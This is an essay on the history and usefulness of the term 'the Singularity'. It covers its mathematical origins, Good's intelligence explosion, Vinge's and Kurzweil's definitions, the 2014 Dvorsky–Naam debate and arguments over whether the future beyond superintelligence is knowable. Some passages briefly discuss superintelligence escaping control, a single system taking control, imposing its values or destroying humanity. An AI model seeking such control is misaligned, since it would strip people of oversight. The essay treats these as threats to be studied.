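# The Singularity: whether to retire the term, and whether it names a known or an unknown future

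## What does "the Singularity" mean, and where did the word come from?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothesised transformation of the world by accelerating technology or by intelligence greater than human. People who use the word often have only one of those causes in mind. Some mean a period when technology changes so fast that unaided people cannot keep up. Others mean the arrival of superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, which could be a computer program, a network or an enhanced person. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction covers both meanings and also includes "the transition to posthumanity".

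Mathematicians used the word "singularity" first, and physicists borrowed it. Futurists took it from both fields, and some of the confusion about what they mean by it began with that borrowing.

### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value grows without limit. Take the formula

1/(T − t)

where t is the present moment and T is some fixed date. Let T be year 100. In year 90 the formula gives 0.1, and in year 99 it gives 1. Five weeks or so before the end it gives 10, and with one hour left it gives nearly 9,000. Name any number, however large, and the formula will pass it before T. At T itself the formula calls for a division by zero, so it has no value at all. In year 101 numbers return, but they are negative. If the formula was supposed to count people or computers, it must have stopped describing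 them at some moment before T.

The value doubles each time the remaining time halves. With ten years left, the next doubling takes five years, the one after that two and a half, and the next fifteen months, so an infinite number of doublings fits into ten years. In exponential growth, by contrast, the doubling time stays the same. Money at a fixed rate of interest grows this way, and the sum becomes enormous but never infinite. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore never reaches a singularity, yet exponential trends are the evidence that people most often cite for the Singularity.

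Another kind of singularity, called an "essential singularity", can make prediction fail without anything becoming infinite. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *What is a singularity?* (2014), on her blog Backreaction, points out that a singularity like the one in 1/(T − t) can be removed by multiplying the formula by (T − t). No multiplication of that sort removes an essential singularity. Her example is the function exp(−1/x) at x = 0. As x shrinks towards zero from the positive side, the function goes smoothly to zero, and so do its slope, the slope of its slope, and every further derivative. Mathematicians use those derivatives to extrapolate a curve from a point. Someone who measured all of them at zero would predict a flat line, but the function rises as soon as x is positive.

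Physicists treat an infinity in their equations as a sign that a theory has failed. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017, in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*) gives the early model of the atom as an example. Physicists first pictured electrons circling a nucleus as planets circle the sun. A calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, ending at zero distance under infinite attraction. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, and over the following decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut sees the singularity at the centre of a black hole as the same kind of sign. General relativity, the current theory of gravity, predicts a point of infinite density there, and physicists use "singularity" as shorthand for an inner core that a better theory will one day describe.

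A black hole also has an event horizon, a surface from inside which nothing, including light, can escape. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, described an observer who follows collapsing matter inward. Once he has crossed the horizon, no force can keep him from the centre, but he meets the final catastrophe only some finite time later. Hossenfelder explains on Backreaction that nothing special happens to him as he crosses, and the laws of physics still work. She wrote her post in exasperation at popular accounts in which people cannot see past the technological singularity "just as we cannot see beyond a black hole's event horizon". The horizon hides things only from observers who stay outside it, whereas the singularity is where general relativity breaks down for every observer.

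Her complaint matters because the two images imply different kinds of ignorance about the future. If superintelligence resembles the centre of a black hole, today's ways of reasoning about society stop applying to it. If it resembles a horizon, the world on the far side may be orderly, but people today are badly placed to see it. Writers on the future who say "event horizon" generally mean the second kind of ignorance, in which present forecasters can say little about what happens after some point in time. "Prediction horizon" is a plainer name for that, and it has the advantage of suggesting that the view may improve as one gets closer, which is not true of a black hole.

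### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a tribute for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept speeding up and how the human way of life was changing with it. Ulam wrote that this gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

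Later writers have inferred a good deal from that sentence. Ulam put no quotation marks around it, gave the conversation no date and did not say which of the two men came up with the word. He mentioned no intelligent machines. Hossenfelder takes "essential singularity" in its technical sense and infers that von Neumann had a breakdown of predictability in mind. Two mathematicians could well have meant that, but one adjective in a paraphrase is weak evidence for it. In a letter of 30 December 1957 to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft as written in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. The phrase "could not continue" means that a state of affairs would end, but Ulam did not say whether anyone could foresee what would replace it.

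The argument about machines came from the British statistician I. J. Good. According to his note on the paper, he gave talks on it in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished a first draft that April. A flyingpenguin blog post, *Good 1964*, reprints the note and the paper's central passage. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better machines of its own kind, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. The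 first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Good argues that machines able to design better machines would produce an intelligence explosion. This requires the gains to hold up from one round of redesign to the next, and in that passage he gives no reason to think they will. If each round yielded half the gain of the round before, the machines would improve forever but never pass a fixed ceiling, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to only 2. Good was also too optimistic about the date. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes him as thinking it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

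Good's term was "intelligence explosion", and the word "singularity" does not appear in the passage. Others applied it later. The philosopher David Chalmers begins his analysis in *The Singularity* by remarking that the explosion Good described is "now often known as" the singularity. In the abstract to his paper, Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. But he didn't try to forecast the later machines, all of which would be designed by ultraintelligent machines: "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

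Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) made "the Singularity" a name. He was a novelist who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*. He recalled in a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed use in the dictionary is his opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* for January 1983. He lists the piece in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his university web page, as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His image was the centre of the black hole, where theory fails,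 and other people later changed it to the event horizon.

Ten years on, Vinge wrote the essay that most later discussions go back to, for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored. The black hole has gone from it. Vinge now defined the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he named the cause as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways it might happen:

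- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single such entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself.

By this time Vinge had looked up Ulam's tribute to von Neumann, and he thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Technological progress without superhuman intelligence would not count as a Singularity, however fast it was.

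Vinge thought that people could not foresee life after this event, because the minds shaping it would no longer be human. But in the same essay that made this idea of an unknowable future famous, he also forecast when the event would happen. Working largely from the steady improvement of computer hardware, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. These claims are consistent, since a person can predict when something will happen without knowing what will follow. Still, even at the start, the question of whether the future was known or unknown did not cleanly divide Vinge from the forecasters.

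Other writers were using the word more loosely before 1993. A story by Marc Stiegler in the April 1989 issue of the magazine *Analog*, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, defines the Singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that trying to keep up will overwhelm people. The definition credits Vinge, in a garbled form, but leaves out his superhuman minds.

In *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil then defined the Singularity as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Vinge had treated it as a point rather than a period. Kurzweil still includes superhuman intelligence, but he expects it to come from people merging with their technology. He sees this merger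 as continuing a trend that goes back through the industrial revolution and the origin of species to the first life on Earth. He puts the Singularity at around 2045, according to AI Impacts' summary of the book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

Kurzweil explains the word's origin with the graph of 1/x and the centre of a black hole, then concedes that neither applies. Strictly speaking, he writes, there will be "no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates will remain finite, although extraordinarily large. This is correct for exponential growth. He expects technology to seem to expand at infinite speed only to people with today's limited, unenhanced minds, so the word as he uses it describes their impression of very fast change.

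His concession weakens one standard objection from physics. Hut compares predictions of a technological singularity to the prediction that atoms would collapse. When a calculation ends in division by zero, he argues, new laws must take over before that point. Kurzweil's calculation never divides by zero. But Hut also warns that no exponential trend can be extrapolated beyond the range in which it holds, and that warning does apply to Kurzweil. Hut judged in 2017 that even Moore's law, the long-standing doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was levelling off.

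Kurzweil's chapter also slightly changes the evidence. It has von Neumann "quoted as saying" what Ulam had only paraphrased, and it cuts the words about changes in the mode of human life, leaving only technology. It then credits von Neumann with the insight that human progress is exponential, but Ulam's phrase was "ever accelerating". An exponential curve accelerates, but so does 1/(T − t), and so do many curves that bend upwards for a while and then flatten. Ulam's 1958 recollection fits all of these equally well.

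### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using the word in enough different ways that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, wrote an essay to sort them out. It first appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had co-founded. He distinguished three schools of thought and described each one's core claim, along with a stronger claim that its bolder members make.

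He named the school of Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart "accelerating change". (He also listed Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, with a question mark.) The school's core claim is that people underestimate how much change is coming, because they intuitively expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Technological change accelerates because new tools help to make newer tools. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago.

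Yudkowsky named only Vinge as a representative of the "event horizon" school. In this view, humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and human brains have produced all social and technological progress. Once technology improves on those brains, through artificial intelligence or direct brain-computer connections, the source of progress changes, and the future becomes different in kind and stranger than most science fiction.

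Good and Yudkowsky both belong to the "intelligence explosion" school. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so if technology can now produce greater intelligence, this creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky says that people with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Change could accelerate even if nobody ever built a mind better than a human one. The event horizon requires only one such mind, or one kind of them, and nothing has to speed up afterwards. An intelligence explosion requires the improvement in intelligence to repeat. Yudkowsky thinks that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Vinge's 1993 essay supports his first point because it combines all three core claims. Vinge starts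 from the acceleration of technology, borrows Good's idea of a runaway growth in intelligence, and concludes that we will have to discard our old models.

The event horizon school makes a modest core claim, that the future will be strange, and a strong claim, that it will be "absolutely unpredictable". A strange future can still be partly predictable. The modern city would have been strange to a medieval peasant, but he could have forecast parts of it if someone had told him about population growth. Anyone who says the Singularity is unknowable therefore needs to show more than that it will be strange.

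Yudkowsky accepted no other schools of thought. He had met many other definitions of the Singularity, but most lacked the premises leading to a conclusion that he thought a school needed. The Extropians, an early movement of technological optimists, had once defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops at its fastest, just before it slows down. Yudkowsky asked why that moment would be interesting, apart from being defined as the Singularity. Seven years later, Hossenfelder put the number of definitions at "like 17".

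He did give priority to Vinge, "who coined the word", and called Vinge's event horizon thesis the original meaning. That credit is fair for the phrase "technological singularity", which nobody has traced in print to before 1983, but less fair for the word "singularity" alone. Ulam had applied it to the human future twenty-five years earlier, in a sentence about accelerating technology. If that use counts, Kurzweil's usage has the earlier precedent, so neither camp can win the argument by appealing to what the word meant first.

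Vinge uses "the Singularity" for the point at which our models of the future fail, while Kurzweil uses it for an event we can predict with models, including the approximate year. Whether the word is worth keeping depends on how much of that future can be predicted and whether the two writers are describing the same thing.

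## Why did George Dvorsky want to retire the term?

In 2014 the futurists George Dvorsky and Ramez Naam agreed that "the Singularity" was a bad name for machines becoming more intelligent than people, though both believed this could happen. Dvorsky was a Canadian transhumanist and a contributing editor at io9, a website about science and science fiction. Naam was a novelist and former Microsoft computer scientist who taught at Singularity University.

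An outside critic set off their debate. In *The End Is A.I.*, published in Popular Science, Erik Sofge called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds". He recalled that the computer scientist Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and that in 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected human-level AI within three to eight years. Sofge saw Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates as more predictions of this kind. He also noted that science-fiction writers tend not to describe the moment when a machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own novella *True Names* (1981), an abandoned piece of security software grows into a mind over the years without anyone noticing.

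Sofge quoted Naam as an ally, saying that engineers were "just building better and better specialized systems". General-purpose language models have since made that description out of date. The article annoyed Dvorsky, who was surprised to see Naam called a "Singularity skeptic" and contacted him. They debated in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, taking three turns each. Sofge was advertising his article on the discussion site Slashdot by 28 May 2014, under the name malachiorion, in *The Singularity Is Sci-Fi's Faith-Based Initiative*. Dvorsky called the article recent, so the debate probably dates from late May or June.

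### Naam's objections

Dvorsky began by saying he was "absolutely convinced" that people would eventually build a machine superintelligence. He treated "Technological Singularity" and "Intelligence Explosion" as two names for what would follow, said he preferred the second, and asked Naam for a definition.

Naam replied that smarter-than-human machines were possible, but much harder to build and further away than enthusiasts believed. He also thought "Singularity" was too grandiose a name. He took the word in its mathematical and physical senses, as a "divide-by-zero moment" or a breakdown of the equations at a black hole. In his view, a machine twice as clever as a person would change the world a lot, but it could not make itself infinitely clever.

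He makes the same case with arithmetic in an essay that first appeared on the novelist Charles Stross's blog, where SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) was quoting it by 15 February. Suppose, says Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. Give the team that builds the first AI an intelligence of 1, and give the AI itself an intelligence of 2. Under this rule a designer four times as clever can produce a mind only twice as clever, so each generation has twice the square root of the intelligence of the one before:

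2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67, 3.83, …

The first redesign raises intelligence by about 40%, and the next raises it by 19%. The series approaches 4, double the intelligence of the first AI, but never passes it. Naam concludes that there would be no take-off.

The square comes from chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods of simulating molecules scale that way. Naam offers it as an analogy and has no measurement of how hard it is to design a mind. The exponent greatly affects the result. If the difficulty grew with the power 1.11 instead of 2, the series would still level off, but at about a thousand times the intelligence of the original team. Mathematically, that is no more a singularity than a ceiling of 4, though this might not reassure the people living through it.

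Dvorsky replied to the point about division by zero by writing, "No one is claiming that." The worry was that AI would go from zero to "a value that's pretty damned high in fairly short order". He imagined a growing population of narrow but powerful programs, some of them improving or copying themselves and competing for resources, too fast for people to follow.

Naam argued from this concession that if nobody meant infinity, people should stop saying "Singularity". That argument relies on etymology, but many words are still used after their original meaning stops fitting. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* also ties the term to a growth rate that goes to infinity, but that is only one of its mathematical meanings. Vinge's definition was about models that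 stop working. Naam mentioned such breakdowns himself, but his argument about the limits of self-improvement doesn't rule them out. A single machine that could outthink everybody might make today's forecasts wrong even if it never improved itself.

His complaint that people use the word for very different things was better founded. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) had already collected many of these meanings. Dvorsky's own website, io9, had published another in *What Is The Singularity And Will You Live To See It?*, which defines the Singularity as the moment when a civilisation changes so much that earlier generations could not comprehend it. Such a change would not require a superintelligence. Dvorsky also demonstrated Naam's point by using the word in two ways during the conversation. At the start he used "Singularity" for an event, the intelligence explosion,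 and in his last turn he defined it as a limit on what people can predict.

Naam also disliked the word's quasi-religious aura. He said people present the Singularity as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty, and that it leads them into "very sloppy and even magical reasoning". Treder (2009), in *Singing the Singularity*, had already thought the concept had become "over-invested with emotion, ideological leanings, and tangential agendas", and wondered whether anyone could recover its value. More recently, Horgan (2025), a science journalist who debated Kurzweil at a Singularity Summit in 2008, writes in *The Singularity Cult* that the cult used to amuse him and now scares him.

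In *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) warns that anyone who popularises the idea will meet journalists and friends who bring up the "Rapture of the Nerds". He answers this religious comparison by saying that one of his routes to superhuman intelligence, a world full of networked sensors and processors, resembles animism much more than apocalypse. A resemblance to religion is in any case no evidence about whether machines will overtake people, and Naam didn't use it as evidence. He objected that "the Singularity will deal with that" doesn't explain how. Someone who says that an intelligence explosion will end poverty doesn't explain how either, although the narrower term at least prompts people to ask what the machines would be doing.

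Naam then explained why he doubted a fast take-off, in which AI systems would improve themselves too quickly for anyone to respond. Many interesting problems are what computer scientists call NP-hard. With the exact methods now known, adding one item to such a problem can double the work, so a computer twice as powerful can handle only one more item. Exponential growth in computing power then produces only slow, steady progress. He added that progress in drug development is slowing exponentially.

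Naam also regards corporations as superhuman intelligences that already work on their own growth. His example is Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Even so, the time computing power took to double stayed roughly constant. Intel is a weaker precedent than Naam suggests, because its chips and software improved but its engineers' brains did not. In an intelligence explosion, the designers improve as well.

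### Dvorsky's proposal

In his last turn, Dvorsky conceded most of the argument. He wrote that Naam was "absolutely right" that the term had lost all meaning, and that it had never had a concise definition. As he understood it, futurists had borrowed the term from cosmology to describe an event horizon. Applied to society, it meant "a social event horizon", a blind spot in our predictions that exists because we cannot grasp what greater-than-human machine intelligence might bring about. He thought "we're okay" as long as people stuck to that definition.

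This definition was not new. According to Treder, the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit were already calling the Singularity an "event horizon". The definition also confuses the singularity with the horizon, the mistake Hossenfelder complained about on Backreaction.

But people had since given the word other definitions, and it had picked up so much baggage that it now suggested "pseudo-futurism". Dvorsky thought this had made "Singularity-denialism fashionable". He was afraid that the word gave sceptics an excuse to laugh at a real danger, whereas Naam feared it made believers careless.

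Dvorsky then proposed retiring the term. He wrote that it was not very useful because "it describes what we don't know rather than what we do know", and he thought our picture of the future was "slowly starting to come into focus". He suggested replacing it with more descriptive names, "perhaps something like" Machine Intelligence Explosion or Superintelligent Digital Ecologies. Naam was delighted and replied, "I love it. More specific terms!"

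### Does the argument work?

The complaint about baggage would apply to any misused word. Dvorsky's more interesting reason concerns knowledge, and written out in steps it looks like this:

1. "The Singularity" names a gap in our knowledge, namely what happens after machines exceed human intelligence.
2. A term that names a gap is not useful.
3. The gap is now closing.
4. So more descriptive terms should replace "the Singularity".

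Dvorsky was making a suggestion in conversation, so it would be unfair to hold him to every word, but his reasoning contains two different arguments. One is that terms for gaps are never useful, which would make the word a mistake from the beginning, whether or not the gap is closing. The other is that the word was useful for a while and is now out of date because the gap is closing. The second argument fits his remarks much better, since he called the narrow definition acceptable just before writing that "the time is right" to retire the term.

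Kurzweil uses the word to name more than a gap in our knowledge, since he gives the Singularity causes and a date. Even Dvorsky's definition includes a claim about the world, that machine intelligence greater than ours would make our predictions fail. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as a radical break in human history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, takes a decade at most, and has outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". Only the last part is an admission of ignorance. Someone could show the rest to be false, for instance by pointing to a transition that had already taken thirty years.

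The weakest step in the argument is the claim that names for ignorance are useless. "Dark matter" is a useful name of this kind. Stars at the edges of galaxies move too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them, and astronomers use the name for whatever supplies the rest of the gravity. They don't know what it consists of, but they can calculate how much of it a galaxy needs and roughly where it must lie, and physicists have built detectors to look for it. The name is useful because researchers can use it to specify what they don't know.

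Under Dvorsky's narrow definition, "the Singularity" would be of some use to forecasters, because it identifies an assumption they should worry about, that humans will still be the most capable minds around. The comparison with dark matter is limited, however, because astronomers have measured their discrepancy, while nobody has yet lived alongside a superintelligence and watched good forecasts fail. In *What the Singularity Actually Means*, Magnus (2026) goes further and claims that people can identify a prediction horizon only from its far side. (Magnus is an AI assistant that wrote the post from a human's outline, so it is hardly an authority, but the objection is reasonable.) That claim seems too strong, since forecasters can check their predictions over time and would see their errors grow as they approached the horizon.

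A name for a gap in our knowledge also has to refer to the same gap for everyone who uses it. If half of all astronomers used "dark matter" for black holes and the other half for interstellar dust, the term would be confusing. So Naam's point that "the Singularity" has many meanings is a better argument against the term than the one about ignorance, which Dvorsky raised after accepting Naam's point.

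Four years earlier, in his 2010 notes, Vinge had split the question of whether the gap was closing into two. He asked whether we now knew more about the world after the Singularity, and answered "no", because "the intelligence of the top players afterwards would be beyond us". He also asked whether we knew more about the run-up, and answered "maybe yes".

Everything Dvorsky foresaw in 2014 would happen before the Singularity. He mentioned an AI arms race between military powers, a huge commercial AI industry, and household devices and infrastructure that attackers could reach through the internet. Some of that was good foresight, but he placed his social event horizon later, when greater-than-human intelligence would change the world. He was no more confident than Vinge about what those changes would be. In *The Worst Lies You've Been Told About the Singularity*, which Gizmodo Australia ran,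 he wrote: "What lies beyond the Singularity is nothing we can imagine".

He was more willing to describe the machines. In the same article, he says a superintelligence probably won't be conscious, won't become kinder as it becomes more intelligent, and will keep pursuing its original goals if its makers have made them unalterable. Perhaps this was the picture he thought was coming into focus. If so, he had learned something about what might cause the blind spot but hadn't removed it.

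*Against The Singularity* gives a more general reason to think that the gap is closing. Our ability to predict the future improves as we collect more data and build better models and bigger computers, so the point beyond which we can't predict keeps moving further away and we never reach it. If that is right, the term refers to nothing, which is a stronger objection than Dvorsky's. But the record of improvement comes entirely from a period in which humans were predicting a world run by other humans, so it is weak evidence of how well they would predict once that changed.

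Even if the gap were closing, that wouldn't mean the name had to change. Wilhelm Röntgen called his discovery "X-rays" in 1895 because he didn't know what they were. Physicists found out within twenty years, but the name is still used.

Another problem with the replacements is that they name different things. "Machine Intelligence Explosion" names a process and implies that it is fast. Yet in his next paragraph Dvorsky wrote that he was "still on the fence" about a fast take-off, and Naam, who welcomed the new terms, had just argued against one. "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies" names a state of affairs in which many systems coexist and compete. Either could occur without the other. A single system taking control would be an explosion without an ecology, and many systems might form an ecology while improving only slowly.

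This is an advantage in one respect, because people can learn something by finding out that a specific term doesn't apply. But neither term means a limit on prediction, so neither can replace "the Singularity" in the only sense that Dvorsky was willing to defend. Someone who adopted both would still need a phrase for that limit, and "prediction horizon" would do.

### Giving up the word and keeping the forecast

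Dvorsky disliked the term but still expected AI and molecular machines to transform civilisation completely, though Sofge's readers might have taken his proposal for a retreat. Another essay on his own site, Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity Isn't Going to Happen*, rejects the forecast itself and argues that people who expect such a transformation have an unrealistic view of how technology changes everyday life. In *The Worst Lies*, Dvorsky calls superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity, except perhaps for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, and predicts that it will probably come from megacorporations and the military. Naam, whose position was between these two, thought that minds greater than ours were possible but would arrive late and improve slowly.

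Dvorsky stated his preference for another name in his opening turn, so Naam did not talk him into it. He also calls "intelligence explosion" a "better term for the Singularity" in a parenthesis in *How Artificial Superintelligence Will Give Birth to Itself*, another article on Gizmodo Australia.

His later headlines follow the same preference. In March 2016, Weird Things' *when every myth you're trying to debunk isn't actually wrong…* took issue with a new list of myths by Dvorsky, Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence Is Wrong*. Editors often write headlines, so the change in wording from the Singularity to AI may not have been his. But one of the myths, that such machines would have to be conscious, also appears in *The Worst Lies*, and his rebuttal would fit either title. In 2021 he wrote an article on how an artificial superintelligence might destroy humanity. Mind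 Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians* called the article one of the most irresponsible pieces on AI that its writer had read in five years, because AI "is and will remain a tool".

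## Why did Vinge think the future beyond superhuman intelligence was unknowable?

Vinge began to doubt that the future beyond superhuman intelligence could be known when he failed to sell a story about a man with computer-enhanced intelligence. He had first tried to write it as a beginner, but his younger sister talked him into giving the computer to a chimpanzee instead. *Analog* published that version, "Bookworm, Run!", in March 1966. When he later submitted the story about the man, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it and told him in a note that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

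An author can give an enhanced chimpanzee human thoughts, but an enhanced human would need better thoughts than the author has. The SF Encyclopedia explains that writers get around this problem by not showing such minds directly, for instance by showing what the same enhancement does to animals instead. Vinge found another way around it in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), which Jo Walton describes in an essay for Reactor. In the novel, most of humanity has disappeared, and the plot follows the people who missed whatever happened.

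By then he was making the same claim about the real future. In an interview with Wired (2012), he recalled telling his 1982 panel that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, but that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". In his 1993 essay, which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that other novelists had run into the same problem. More and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology might do, "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their strangest beings millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. First galactic empires and then even interplanetary ones seemed to belong to somebody other than humans.

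This is evidence about novelists, who have to decide what their characters want and what they say to each other. Someone who only wants to know whether people will survive needs to know much less.

### Faster minds and stranger minds

Vinge's essay describes two ways for a mind to surpass ours. The first, "weak superhumanity", is to think as a human does, only faster. A novelist can still write such a character by spending a month working out what the character thinks of in a moment. The second, "strong superhumanity", would differ from human thought in kind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought many speculations about superintelligence had imagined only faster humans.

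He then described strongly superhuman minds in some detail, which is odd given his view that the future beyond them was unknowable. They would probably communicate at many different rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. Vinge thought the new era would not fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

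This seems to me a better reason to expect our models to fail than the difference in intelligence. Economists count workers, courts assign debts and governments count votes, all assuming that they can tell where one person stops and the next begins. Models built on that assumption would break if a mind could split into a thousand for an afternoon and merge again by evening. But this argument depends on a claim about what the world would be like after the Singularity.

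Vinge put it more bluntly to the journalist Kevin Kelly (1995) in *Singular Visionary*. He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, machines smarter than any human would soon follow, and "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The closest analogy he found was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom. But in the same answer he said this would be "the end of the human era", which is a prediction about what lies beyond that point.

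Vinge usually used a goldfish to illustrate the limits of human understanding. In a 2008 interview with David Orban, published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. He added that he was probably more inclined than most people to think that nobody could see past the event horizon. He discussed the goldfish comparison again in a 2019 podcast with Mark Pesce.

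The goldfish analogy shows that one mind can be completely unable to understand another, but it gives no reason to think that people would be that limited in understanding a superhuman intelligence. That depends on whether understanding comes in endless degrees, with every mind baffled by those far enough above it, or whether a mind that passes some threshold can follow all others at least roughly.

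### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's claims examined properly, because he thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely to test any one idea (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson 1998). He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join in on the Extropians' mailing list. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* later reprinted contributions from eight of the commentators under Hanson's title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues 2013).

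Hanson limited the discussion to Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky (1998) quotes this remark in *Re: Singularity* and rejects the restriction. He prefers to discuss "Earth's Singularity", saying that Vinge noticed the Singularity but did not invent it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that progress would become extremely fast, which Bostrom called "verticality"; that superintelligence would arrive; and that nobody could predict the results. If superintelligence arrived in a burst of very fast progress, but people had foreseen what it would do, would that count as a Singularity? Bostrom regarded this as a question about words, but he wanted an answer so that people would not misunderstand one another.

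He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because it created "a mental block". He also noticed that calling the world after the Singularity unknowable implies both that we know little about it and that we cannot find out. I will call this claim *strong unknowability*, meaning that people today can know nothing useful about the world after superhuman intelligence. *Weak unknowability* is the claim that progress after that point would be harder to understand than past progress, but not impossible.

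Bostrom argued that anyone who believed the strong claim of unknowability would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. We choose actions by comparing their likely results, and if the strong claim is true, we cannot foresee any results to compare.

Someone who believed in strong unknowability might still want to delay the Singularity out of fondness for the present, but could not call one way of bringing it about safer than another. That consequence is discouraging, but it doesn't make strong unknowability false. Vinge still wanted to make such comparisons. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that people have the freedom to "establish initial conditions" and so make events less harmful, although it may be hard to tell which nudge is the right one.

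In reply to a related worry, Transpolitica argues that the future can be both unpredictable and urgent. We can expect superintelligent beings to have ideas we cannot now conceive, and so expect profound changes, without knowing what those ideas will be. Transpolitica compares the situation to a nuclear bomb that a terrorist has connected to a trigger. The argument is a fair defence of weak unknowability. But people would hurry to disarm the bomb because they know what bombs do, and if strong unknowability is true, we can know nothing comparable about superintelligence.

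Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent superintelligences competed, he thought forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Since people would create the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which it would then have the power to impose on the world. A forecaster could therefore begin with the values that the most influential people were likely to hold at the time. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because each set of values would put the world on its own track to a particular end.

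The track hypothesis depends on the creators getting the values right, and Bostrom admitted that they might make a serious mistake. Even if they didn't, he said, we might know that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible and still be unable to work out what the universe would have to look like, or how living in it would feel. In that sense he accepted that posthumans could be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish.

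His expanding sphere also conflicted with Vinge's suggestion to Kelly that the Singularity might explain why astronomers see no other civilisations. Perhaps, Vinge had said, they have all become too weird for anyone to interact with. But a civilisation spreading at that speed would be hard to miss. Vinge partly conceded this in 1998, writing in reply to another commentator that self-destruction would explain their apparent absence better than the Singularity does.

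### Can a lesser mind understand a greater one?

Hanson rejected the goldfish analogy. He denied that minds fall on a single scale, with each one baffled by anything much higher up. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and can use it to describe minds very unlike their own. So how well one mind can understand the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds, not on which is cleverer.

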